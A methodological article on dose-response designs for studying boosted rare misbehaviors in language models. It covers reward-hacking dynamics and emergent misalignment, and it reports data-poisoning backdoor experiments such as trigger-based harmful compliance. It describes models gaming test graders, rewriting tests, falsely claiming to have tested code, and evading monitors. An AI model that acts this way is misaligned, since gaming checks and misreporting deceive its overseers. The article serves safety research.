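# Dose-response designs for checking whether a boosted behavior keeps the same mechanism

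## Why researchers boost rare behaviors, and what could change when they do

AI safety researchers often have to make a misbehavior more common before they can study it. Suppose a company trains a language model to write code, and an automatic test suite grades every attempt. In about one attempt in a thousand, the model cheats by writing a program that exits before any test has run, and the grader counts the clean exit as a pass. A researcher wants to know what leads the model to do this, whether the same model misbehaves outside of coding, and what would stop it. Five thousand attempts yield only about five cases, too few to answer these questions. So the researcher adds worked examples of cheating to the training data and trains the model again, and the new model cheats in a third of its attempts. That provides plenty of cases, but they come from a different model than the one the researcher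 was asking about. A dose-response design is a way to check whether the findings also apply to the original model. The researcher repeats the experiment with different numbers of planted examples and looks at whether the results change gradually or abruptly.

### The training terms

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers give a model prompts together with the answers they want, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of being given answers, a grader scores them, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more probable. Researchers call the model the policy when they describe it as choosing responses. A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to final answer.

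Both kinds of training involve chance, for instance in the order of the examples or in which rollouts the model happens to produce. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so two runs with the same settings and different seeds give two somewhat different models. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ran reinforcement learning on coding models 325 times and found that even runs of a single recipe differed in their onset, the training step at which half of the rollouts cheat. (The word has an unfortunate double. To seed training data with a behavior means to plant examples of it there, and has nothing to do with random numbers.)

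Exiting before the tests is a case of reward hacking, earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely using a task with two rewards. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and it can edit both the problem file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the arithmetic is right. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. For example, the model may have rewritten the test or changed the target to a number it could reach.

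Reward hacking in coding is a concern mainly because it could lead to emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) summarizes the original demonstration by Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. Researchers at Anthropic later reported a similar spread from reward hacking. It takes many cases to determine whether a particular rare hack carries this risk.

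### Rarity and boosting

Some misbehaviors are much rarer than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports some, such as working around broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. During the training of one Anthropic model, attempts to get past network restrictions occurred in about 0.05% of episodes, according to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the company's findings. Others are common enough to study without boosting, such as severe monitor evasion and severe misreporting of success, which *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports in around 2% each of 8,600 real coding sessions.

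Even measuring how often a rare behavior occurs takes many attempts. To detect that a countermeasure halves a rate of one in a thousand, at the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, a researcher needs about 47,000 attempts with the countermeasure and as many without it. Detecting that it halves a rate of 20% takes only about 200 of each.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because it can only reinforce what the model has done. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy policy to illustrate that a trait cannot grow or shrink if none of the available responses display it. Deng and colleagues drew between 16 and 64 rollouts per problem in their runs. If a model cheats once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% to 6.2% of groups of that size will contain any cheating. Rare hacks sometimes become common without a boost, but researchers cannot count on it.

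Boosting means deliberately making a rare behavior more frequent in training so that researchers can study it. They plant examples in the fine-tuning data, describe the behavior in the prompt, train the model on invented articles about it, or adjust settings to make the model explore more widely. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute reproduction of Anthropic's experiments, used prompt hints, invented documents and exploration settings in a single project.

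The dose is the strength of the boost, such as the fraction of planted examples, the explicitness of the hint, or the size of the exploration setting. The natural dose is the unboosted training condition, which is the one the researcher wants to learn about. Both are different from the realized rate, which is how often the trained model shows the behavior. For example, planting cheating in 5% of the examples led one small model in *Countdown-Code* to cheat in about 40% of its attempts, because reinforcement learning amplified the planted behavior.

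### The step from the boosted model to the rare case

Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, and they call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Golechha and colleagues say that findings from the organism, and countermeasures built on it, have to hold for the model one is worried about. Their rule of thumb is that the closer the organism's training is to a plausible way for the behavior to arise in practice, the more one can expect the internal representations to match. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that work testing interpretability tools on such organisms mostly assumes that they resemble deployed models.

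Findings at a high dose hold at the natural dose only if boosting changed how often the behavior occurs without changing the mechanism that produces it.

The coding model shows how this can fail. Suppose the original model cheats as a fallback, exiting early after it works on a problem and finds no solution. Khalifa and colleagues saw OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally cheat when it could not find a correct answer. The planted examples, however, show early exits on problems of every difficulty, so the boosted model simply learns to open its program with an exit line. Giving the boosted model more time to think does nothing, though it would have removed most of the original model's cheating. The researcher could also overrate a countermeasure. A filter that blocks the exit line would completely stop the boosted model's cheating, but the original, still unable to solve the problem, might fall back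 on some other trick.

Each way of boosting a behavior raises a different concern. Golechha and colleagues worried that a model with the exploit's code in its prompt might merely copy it, and so learn nothing that generalizes. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broader misalignment in models that discovered their hacks without any planted knowledge. They think invented documents about reward hacking might lead a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious persona. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that fine-tuning on exploits mostly strengthened those the models could already find when prompted, but one or two kinds appeared only after fine-tuning. In those cases, boosting may have added a new behavior rather than strengthened an existing one.

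### What "same mechanism" can mean

Two models can have the same mechanism at three levels, and a claim that boosting preserved it is vague until one says which.

The shallowest level is the visible strategy, which is what a reader sees in the transcripts. Two models share a visible strategy if both exit before the tests run, but not if one of them rewrites the test file instead.

The next level down is the causal internal feature. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that accompany a behavior. Often the pattern is a direction, a fixed combination of those numbers. It counts as causal if intervening on it changes the behavior, so that adding it makes the model cheat more and removing it makes the model cheat less. Showing that the pattern tends to be present when the model cheats is not enough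 to establish this.

A model's learned disposition is what it would do in situations that training did not cover. This may be a narrow habit or something closer to a goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that favors whatever actions the model believes will lead to some outcome, such as reward. This definition summarizes inputs and outputs, without claiming that the network has a distinct part corresponding to a motivation. Researchers could therefore determine a model's disposition and still not know which features implement it.

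Two coding models could each exit early in a third of their attempts for different reasons. One has memorized the exit trick, while the other has learned to look for anything the grader will accept, and early exit is the easiest option. Their transcripts are indistinguishable. If the researcher then repairs the grader so that an early exit fails, the first model goes back to honest attempts, while the second starts to edit the tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the number of available hacks determines which model a researcher gets, because memorizing the hacks is the simplest solution when there are only a few. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which neither model misbehaves. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' intent act identically as long as the grader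 rewards what the developers intend. The researchers separated the two by changing what the models believed about the grader.

The same disposition can also produce different strategies. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to override a test later hardcoded the answers to the visible tests in an unfamiliar benchmark. Khalifa and colleagues interpret these as two techniques expressing one disposition. The evidence on whether misaligned models share internal features is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a direction taken from one misaligned model made a second model more misaligned, where both were trained from the same base on different data. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three independently trained misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction.

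The mechanism that matters for the extrapolation is the internal computation that causes the behavior. Researchers cannot yet inspect that whole computation, so they identify it by what it generalizes to, what suppresses it and which internal features drive it. If the boosted and original behaviors follow the same visible strategy, that alone is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

### Doses, seeds and readouts

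The remedy comes from pharmacology. Pharmacologists who want to understand a drug do not stop at comparing one treated group with one placebo group. They give several groups different doses and plot the response against the dose. The curve may climb steadily, level off, stay flat up to a threshold and then rise, or turn back down, and each shape rules out some accounts of how the drug works. (Toxicologists use such curves to reason from large doses to small ones, which has troubles of its own.)

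Applied to the coding model, the design is a grid. Along one side run the doses, say cheating in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the fine-tuning examples, with 0% as the natural dose. Along the other run the seeds, say five. Each of the thirty cells is a complete training run that yields one model, and on every model the researcher takes the same three readouts:

- generalization, or how often the model misbehaves on tasks unlike those it trained on;
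- response to suppression, or how far a fixed countermeasure brings the cheating down;
- an internal signature, a measurement on the activations or weights that accompanies the behavior, such as the activity of one feature.

The experiment produces three curves, with the spread across training runs shown at every dose. Without the spread, the curves would be hard to interpret. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that models that differ only in training seed can reach nearly equal accuracy and still generalize differently. With a single run per dose, a jump between 5% and 10% might just reflect an unusual run at 10%.

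A smaller experiment would compare one boosted condition with one control. The control is often a model trained where cheating cannot succeed, such as the one in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which was trained in the same coding environment with every loophole patched. This comparison can show that reward hacking, rather than the training in general, caused some wider misbehavior, but it can't show whether the mechanism stayed the same. Suppose the boosted model misbehaves on 12% of unrelated tasks and the control on 0.1%. The 12% could come from the process behind the rare natural cheating, now running more often, or equally from a new process that took over as the dose increased. Both explanations fit both measurements, and only intermediate doses can distinguish them, provided the explanations predict different values there. Lower doses are also closer to the natural case that researchers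 want to understand, though at the natural dose itself, measurement is limited by the same rarity that made boosting necessary.

Raising the dose usually also raises the realized rate, so a readout may climb only because the model cheats more. A matched-rate comparison removes this confound by comparing models that cheat equally often after different amounts or kinds of boosting. Models with equal rates can still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues show two models with the same 71% rate of the target behavior, one of which repeats itself in ordinary conversation. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, kept rates close across training methods and still found large differences in what interpretability tools could recover.

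The shape of the curves is not enough to show whether a boosted behavior keeps the same mechanism. One mechanism can replace another so gradually that every readout changes smoothly all the way down, so smooth curves don't guarantee that findings from the boosted models apply to the rare case. A curve may also have a break, which is a dose at which the readout jumps, changes slope or reverses direction. A single mechanism with a threshold can produce a jump, so a break doesn't prove that a different mechanism takes over there, or that findings from above it are of little use for understanding the behavior below.

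## The curve to expect if the mechanism stays the same

To judge whether a jump in a dose-response curve points to a new mechanism, a researcher needs to know what curve an unchanged mechanism would produce. This curve is easiest to work out for the realized rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in dose into a very large difference in that rate.

Suppose that planting examples changes only how often the coding model cheats when reinforcement learning begins, not how it cheats. The cheating rate p starts at p₀ and climbs because cheating earns more reward than an honest failure. Its path is easiest to follow in log-odds, also called the logit, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rate of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9, 1% has −4.6, and 50%, which marks onset, has 0.

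### How a rewarded behavior grows

Biologists use replicator dynamics to describe a population in which each type multiplies at a rate set by its fitness. Here the types are cheating and honest rollouts. At every training step, multiply the probability of each type by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the odds. If the factor for cheating is eˢ times the factor for honesty, the log-odds of cheating therefore rise by s at every step:

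logit(p) = logit(p₀) + s·t

Onset comes when the left side reaches zero, at

t = −logit(p₀)/s

With s = 0.1, a model reaches onset at step 69 if it starts at 0.1%, step 46 if it starts at 1%, and step 22 if it starts at 10%. Each tenfold increase in the initial rate makes onset about 23 steps earlier.

Some forms of reinforcement learning come close to this. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) approximates the change in the average amount of a feature after a small update as the learning rate times the covariance between that feature and the reward. For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between responses with and without the behavior. This gives the replicator rule, with s equal to the learning rate times that difference.

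Plain policy gradient is slower at the start. A softmax policy has a score (logit) for each possible response and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Plain policy gradient moves the scores in the direction that most increases the expected reward. With only two responses, cheating and honest, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores and grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). Growth is therefore slow when nearly all rollouts are honest, because there is little contrast between them to learn from, and it slows again when nearly all of them cheat, because there is little left to learn.

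GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, falls in between. It draws a group of rollouts for each prompt and computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. When cheating is rare, the standard deviation is small, so the division magnifies the advantages of the few cheating rollouts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives the resulting change in a toy policy's scores. If cheating is the only source of differences in reward, averaging that change over large groups shows that the log-odds of cheating grow at a rate proportional to the square root of p(1 − p).

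A lower p₀ delays onset by a different amount under each of these rules. If p₀ is small, halving it adds a fixed delay of 0.69/s steps under replicator dynamics, multiplies the time to onset by about 1.4 under GRPO, and doubles that time under plain policy gradient.

The next table shows how this affects a dose-response curve. The speed of each rule is set so that an initial rate of 1% reaches 50% at step 100, and the table gives the rate at step 100 for other initial rates.

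| Initial rate | Replicator dynamics | GRPO (large groups) | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.25% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% | 92% | 98% |
| 4% | 80% | 97% | 99% |

Under plain policy gradient, a model that starts out cheating 0.5% of the time has barely changed after 100 steps, while one that starts at 2% cheats almost every time. Plotted against the dose, the final rate would stay near zero, rise sharply and then level off. Yet the mechanism is the same in every case, since cheating rollouts earn more reward and so become more probable. Replicator dynamics give a gentler slope, but it can also look like a threshold if the doses are far apart. For example, initial rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% lead to final rates of 1%, 9%, 50% and 92%.

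Where a cliff of this kind appears depends on when training stops. If the researcher doubles the training to 200 steps, the initial rate that just reaches 50% falls from 1% to about 0.5% under plain policy gradient, to about 0.26% under GRPO, and to about 0.01% under replicator dynamics. Researchers can therefore easily check any apparent threshold by training longer. If the threshold moves to lower doses, it probably marks the doses at which the behavior had enough time to rise sharply.

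The initial rate is different from the dose. Planted examples, hints and exploration settings each raise the initial rate in a different way, and the rate produced by planted examples follows its own curve as their fraction changes.

### A keyword experiment with different starting rates

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) comes close to a direct test of these growth rules. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. Checking the story for that word shows whether the model hacked, so no one has to make a judgment call. Prime Intellect chose words that the untrained model used at very different rates and trained separately on each for 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per batch.

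The last column of the table below applies the replicator formula to the published results. If growth followed that formula with one common strength of selection, every entry would be the same.

| Word | Initial rate | Expected uses per batch at the start | Step at which half of stories use it | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 0.23 |
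| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

The implied s is nearly equal for "forgotten" and "midnight", as replicator dynamics require. It then drops by almost half for "ocean" and "copper", and halves again for "Tuesday". If s had stayed at 0.23, "Tuesday" would have reached 50% by about step 28. The drop comes where the expected number of uses per batch falls below about one.

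That coincidence suggests that the cause is a scarcity of samples. A batch in which no story contains the word carries no information about the hidden reward, and at the initial rate about 81% of the "Tuesday" batches would have lacked the word. But growth that depends on p(1 − p), or on its square root, would also be slower at low rates, even with unlimited samples. The square-root rule fits fairly well. With a single constant chosen to fit all five words, it predicts that they arrive at about steps 9, 24, 44, 54 and 75, against the observed 11, 18, 44, 45 and slightly over 100. Plain policy gradient fits badly because it predicts that the common words arrive much too early and the rare ones much too late.

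Scarcity also affects the square-root rule, which assumes groups large enough to contain some hits. When a group of G rollouts usually contains none and occasionally one, the same GRPO calculation gives average growth proportional to p times the square root of G − 1. So below about one hit per group, growth falls off faster as the behavior gets rarer, and larger groups increase it. A researcher could separate the effects by holding the word fixed and changing the group size. More rollouts per prompt should make onset earlier if scarcity contributes to the slowdown, but should make no difference on average if the slowdown comes only from the p(1 − p) term.

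Prime Intellect's data cannot settle this, because every dose was a different word. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key or copper-colored leaves. "Tuesday" does not, and the model had to write a different kind of story to include it, so "Tuesday" could have been slower for reasons unrelated to its rarity. The initial rates are also uncertain. All of them are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured each on 640 stories and that the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single use. One use in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.01% to nearly 0.9%.

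Prime Intellect also reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of takeoff in every run where the model hacked. This is little evidence for the p(1 − p) term, because the variance of any yes-or-no quantity is p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% under any of the growth rules.

The strength of selection can change even when the hidden reward stays the same. In a related set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" alongside visible writing rules, such as using no commas, and varied only how those rules counted toward the reward. The hidden word reached half of the responses at step 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed. When the model earned partial credit on seven rules, the word took until step 77, because the hack had to compete with the reward the model could keep gaining by following the rules. A boost that also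 makes the honest task easier or harder will therefore shift the curve even if the mechanism of the cheating stays the same.

### Predicting onset from the whole recipe

Prime Intellect concluded that the baseline frequency of a hack can predict when it emerges, but Deng and colleagues found that baseline frequency is not enough to predict this in coding. Across their 325 runs, some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset than models that had hardly hacked. They could also shift onset for the same starting model by changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per problem. More rollouts made onset earlier, as expected if the scarcity of hacks slows the early phase.

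They built a simulator, SimHack, that predicts the onset of a planned run from a few cheaper ones. It ignores the network's weights. For every training problem it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes, a correct solution, a hack or anything else, and estimates the starting values from rollouts of the untrained model. It then imitates training one step at a time. It draws simulated rollouts for the problems that the recipe schedules at that step, and compares the reward of each with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does. From these comparisons it computes an update to the log-odds of hacking and of solving each problem, measured against the third outcome:

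new offset = old offset + η·(A × old offset + b)

The offset is how far training has moved the log-odds from their starting value, and η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens earlier changes. b adds a new change that can also affect problems the model has not just attempted, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns how A and b depend on the sampled outcomes from the reference runs. The full version also smooths the updates over time. With a single problem, two outcomes and A set to zero, the rule reduces to the square-root growth described above, because the normalized rewards introduce the same factor.

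Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight unseen recipes on a model with 4 billion. They checked the predictions by training the larger model ten times on each recipe. SimHack's predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the target recipe were off by 23.5%, because onset varies widely between runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five-run estimates.

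The transfer between model sizes is encouraging for dose-response designs because it shows that one set of growth rules can describe runs with quite different curves. However, a simple formula with a constant s leaves out influences such as the order of the training problems. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to pick four orderings of the same problems, and in real training these delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings. In the replicator formula, that delay is equivalent to roughly halving s without changing p₀.

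A researcher could fit such a simulator to runs at some doses and use it to predict the curves at the others. A high-dose run in which hacking rises sharply much earlier or later than predicted would deserve a closer look. A match would be weaker evidence about the mechanism, because SimHack records only whether a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. It would fit just as well if the boosted model hacked for a new reason but at the predicted rate.

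### Traits that rise along with the behavior

A dose-response experiment measures more than the realized rate. It also measures behaviors that training may never have rewarded, such as lying about test results or misbehaving outside of coding. These can rise with the dose too, so researchers need to know how large a rise to expect from the change in frequency alone.

George Price worked out the relevant accounting in 1970, for gene frequencies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives the same equation for a model in training. Give each rollout a trait score z, which might be 1 if it contains a lie and 0 if it does not. Let w be the rollout's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait score then changes by

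Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both taken over rollouts from the model before the update. The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if the rollouts that became more probable tend to be the ones with high scores. The remaining part is the transmission term, which covers changes in the score of a given rollout. If the score depends only on the text, it cannot change, because a lie remains a lie whichever version of the model produces it, and the transmission term is then zero.

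If z is 1 for a cheating rollout and 0 for an honest one, the selection term equals p(1 − p) times the difference in w between cheating and honest rollouts. Replicator dynamics, GRPO and plain policy gradient all fit this form and differ only in how that difference depends on p.

The selection term can make a trait more common even when the reward does not depend on that trait. Suppose that 30% of the coding model's cheating rollouts also contain a false claim to have tested the program, compared with 2% of its honest ones. The grader never reads these claims. If training multiplies the probability of every cheating rollout by one factor and of every honest rollout by another, false claims will appear in 4.8% of rollouts when the model cheats 10% of the time, in 16% when it cheats half the time, and in 27.2% when it cheats 90% of the time. The paper calls such a trait a hitchhiker. In its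 toy policy, a trait that was only correlated with good answers became more common throughout training, although it did not affect the reward.

Prime Intellect's stories contain a likely example. Training the model to write "Tuesday" made "iron" more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Stories that mention a weekday seem to be concrete adventures more often than fairy tales, so the other words probably changed because the genre did. Training the model to write "copper", which was nearly as rare at the start, had almost no effect on other words.

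Hitchhiking can itself produce a threshold. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, another small open model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To test whether the model would follow wrong suggestions, the researchers compared how often it picked a particular wrong option when the prompt suggested that option and when it suggested a different wrong one. After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time showed almost no tendency to follow wrong suggestions, while those trained at 50% or more followed nearly every one.

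On a dose-response plot, this is a break between 25% and 50%. The break probably occurs because selection favors following the suggestion only if doing so earns more reward than ignoring it. In a question with four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. Somewhere above 25%, the covariance becomes positive, and 100 updates are then enough to raise the behavior almost to its ceiling. The summed selection terms matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition.

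The Price equation is an identity, so it holds whether the model follows suggestions for one reason or for several. This close match is therefore not evidence that the mechanism stayed the same across conditions. The paper describes the equation as a way to account for past changes, and forecasting requires further assumptions about how the covariance will evolve. *Value Dynamics* makes such a forecast for models trained on answers that a judge selects. The first-round spread of the candidate answers and the first-round correlation between the judge's preferences and a value predicted where that value ended up.

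The transmission term is more informative about mechanism if the trait is internal. Let z be the activity of a feature inside the network as it processes a given text. If boosting changes only how often the model cheats, z should stay the same for the same text. If the network instead starts to process the same cheating program differently, the change will appear in the transmission term. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports an experiment on internal features in which the selection term predicted step-by-step changes with a correlation of 0.98. But the researchers froze the layers up to the one they measured, which forced transmission to zero. The result shows that selection can be tracked inside a network, but not how large the transmission term is when all layers can change.

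Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework developed by researchers at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework divides the change in a trait's frequency among the training pressures that cause it, and measures each pressure. These measurements could help researchers study boosted models, because planted examples are often all of one kind. Such examples may raise the rate of cheating and also change which sort of cheating training favors.

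### When the same selection process picks a different winner

So far the model has had only one way to cheat. If it has two ways, the training process can stay the same at every dose and still produce models with different mechanisms.

Suppose the coding model sometimes cheats by a memorized early exit and sometimes by searching for whatever the grader will accept. The search works on more problems, so its log-odds relative to honest attempts grow by 0.10 per step, compared with 0.08 for the memorized exit. The search begins at 0.1% of rollouts at every dose, because the planted examples show only early exits. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio of memorized exits to searches shrinks by a factor of about 7.4 over 100 steps, whatever the dose. If the exits also start at 0.1%, they make up 12% of the cheating by the end. If planting raises their starting rate to 1%, they make up 58%, and at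 10% they make up 93%, because 100 steps is too few for the faster-growing search to overtake them.

*Physics of RL* studies this kind of race in a mathematical toy model, where reasoning about reward competes with behaviors that earn high reward without it. The rarer the reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to win. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Crossing it changes the kind of model that training produces, even though the selection rule is the same on both sides.

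When strategies compete like this, one tends to dominate in the end. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of rollouts that a training update strengthens or weakens together. They prove that under GRPO and two related methods, if the learning rate is small and accuracy has not collapsed, training will with high probability concentrate nearly all of the probability mass for a given prompt on one strategy. That strategy may not be the one that was most common at the start. In one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments, faulty solutions that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common at first and clear hardcoding of answers was much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate.

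An average trait score can hide such a change, because two strategies may produce the same total rate of cheating. Tracking the whole distribution of types helps, and Mann's *The Price Equation Since Price* derives a version of the equation for this purpose that covers traits that are categories rather than amounts. For the coding model, the categories could be early exits, rewritten tests and hardcoded answers, though these are still only visible strategies.

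### Plotting readouts against the realized rate

The dose is therefore a poor horizontal axis for judging whether the mechanism changed. A sharp change along that axis may reflect the growth rule, the length of training or the difficulty of the honest task. Plotting each readout against the realized rate of the behavior addresses this problem. If boosting changed only that rate, the dose can affect a readout only through the rate, and the points from all doses should fall on one curve.

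For a trait within the same rollouts, the curve is a straight line. In the earlier example, the share of false claims is 2% plus 28 percentage points times the rate of cheating, at every dose. For misbehavior on unrelated tasks, theory does not determine the curve's shape. It might bend or even have a threshold, since a model may need to cheat often before it starts misbehaving on other tasks. The only prediction is that the curve is the same at every dose.

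The matched-rate comparison applies this test at a single rate. Saving copies of the model during training makes it possible to apply the test at many rates. A run that begins at 1% and ends at 95% passes through 10%, 30% and 50%, so each dose yields a curve and not just a final value. Plotting the realized rate in log-odds works best, because the difference between 98% and 99.8% is hard to see on an ordinary scale and may reflect many more training steps.

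Suppose the coding model with 2% planted examples cheats in 40% of its attempts after 80 steps, and the one with 20% planted examples reaches the same rate after 25. If both misbehave on about 6% of unrelated tasks at that cheating rate, and also match each other when they cheat 20% and 60% of the time, the data fit a change in frequency alone, even if the final rates differed sharply between the two doses. If the rates of misbehavior on unrelated tasks are instead 6% and 15%, something other than frequency differs. Planting may have favored another strategy, as in the race between memorized exits and searching, or the planted examples may have carried another trait that spread with the cheating.

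Low-dose runs need more training steps to reach any given rate, and other properties of the model drift during those extra steps. To estimate the drift, the researcher can train a control for each run from the same starting point and for the same number of steps, but with the loophole closed, and take the same readouts. If the controls show the same gap between doses, the gap comes from the planting or the extra training rather than from learning to cheat.

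## Varying the fraction of training data that shows the behavior

When a researcher plants examples of a behavior in the fine-tuning data, the dose is simply the fraction of examples that show the behavior. But the researcher can change that fraction in several ways, which produce different dose-response curves.

Suppose the coding model's fine-tuning data contain 100 examples of cheating and 1,900 honest ones, so the fraction is 5%. To reach 20%, the researcher can keep the total at 2,000 and swap 300 of the honest examples for cheating ones. The researcher can also keep the 100 cheating examples and drop all but 400 of the honest ones, or add 375 cheating examples to the original 2,000.

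Swapping honest examples for cheating ones quadruples the number of cheating examples. Dropping honest examples keeps that number fixed but shortens training, from 625 weight updates to 156 with batches of 16 and five passes over the data. If the model learns to cheat once it has seen enough cheating examples, swapping will produce a dose-response curve, but dropping honest examples may produce none. If the honest examples affect which prompts the model associates with cheating, the two curves can run in opposite directions.

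Planted data can increase a behavior without demonstrating it. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that only described reward hacking, and the rate at which it tried to overwrite a test function rose from 0.02% to 0.09% (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). They did not vary the fraction of these documents, and the experiments that do vary a fraction all use examples of the behavior.

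### When the number of examples matters

The best evidence for counting examples comes from research on data poisoning. An attacker plants training data to give a model a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish follows a trigger, and trained three models with different seeds in each setting.

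Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of the documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect changed little across a roughly twentyfold difference in the fraction.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. How often it complied depended mostly on the number of planted examples, and hardly changed when the whole dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, 50% compliance requires about 17 planted examples in the smallest dataset and about 20 in the largest. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

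These fine-tuning runs are limited as a test of dilution. For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, the researchers included a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. They enlarged the dataset only by adding harmless, unrelated examples, so the planted examples and their closest counterparts were always equal in number.

The number of planted examples does not fully determine the dose either. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In a similar experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters needed more planted examples when they were packed densely into each batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data, and dense packing spreads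 the same examples over fewer updates. The order of the data matters too. When the planted examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterward removed the backdoor almost entirely.

### A sweep in which the fraction matters

Khalifa and colleagues varied the fraction of training examples that showed reward hacking in Countdown-Code, their arithmetic task in which a model can also edit the problem file and the test file that checks its answer. In their first dataset, the hacks were a by-product of an ordinary training recipe. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Hacks also pass the test, so about 1.2% of the kept solutions, or roughly 190, were hacks. When eight models went through reinforcement learning without fine-tuning on this data, only two learned to hack. When the other six were fine-tuned on it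 first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking in over 96% of their attempts, but Llama-3.1-8B still almost never hacked, and two 3-billion-parameter models stayed below 20%.

To find out whether the small models had seen too little hacking, the researchers made three datasets of 2,000 examples each, containing 5%, 10% and 20% hacks respectively. They fine-tuned three small models on each dataset and then applied reinforcement learning. All three models learned to hack even at 5%, and higher fractions made hacking rise sharply earlier. One model's hacking rate converged to about 80% at every dose, while the other two models' rates still differed between doses at the end of training.

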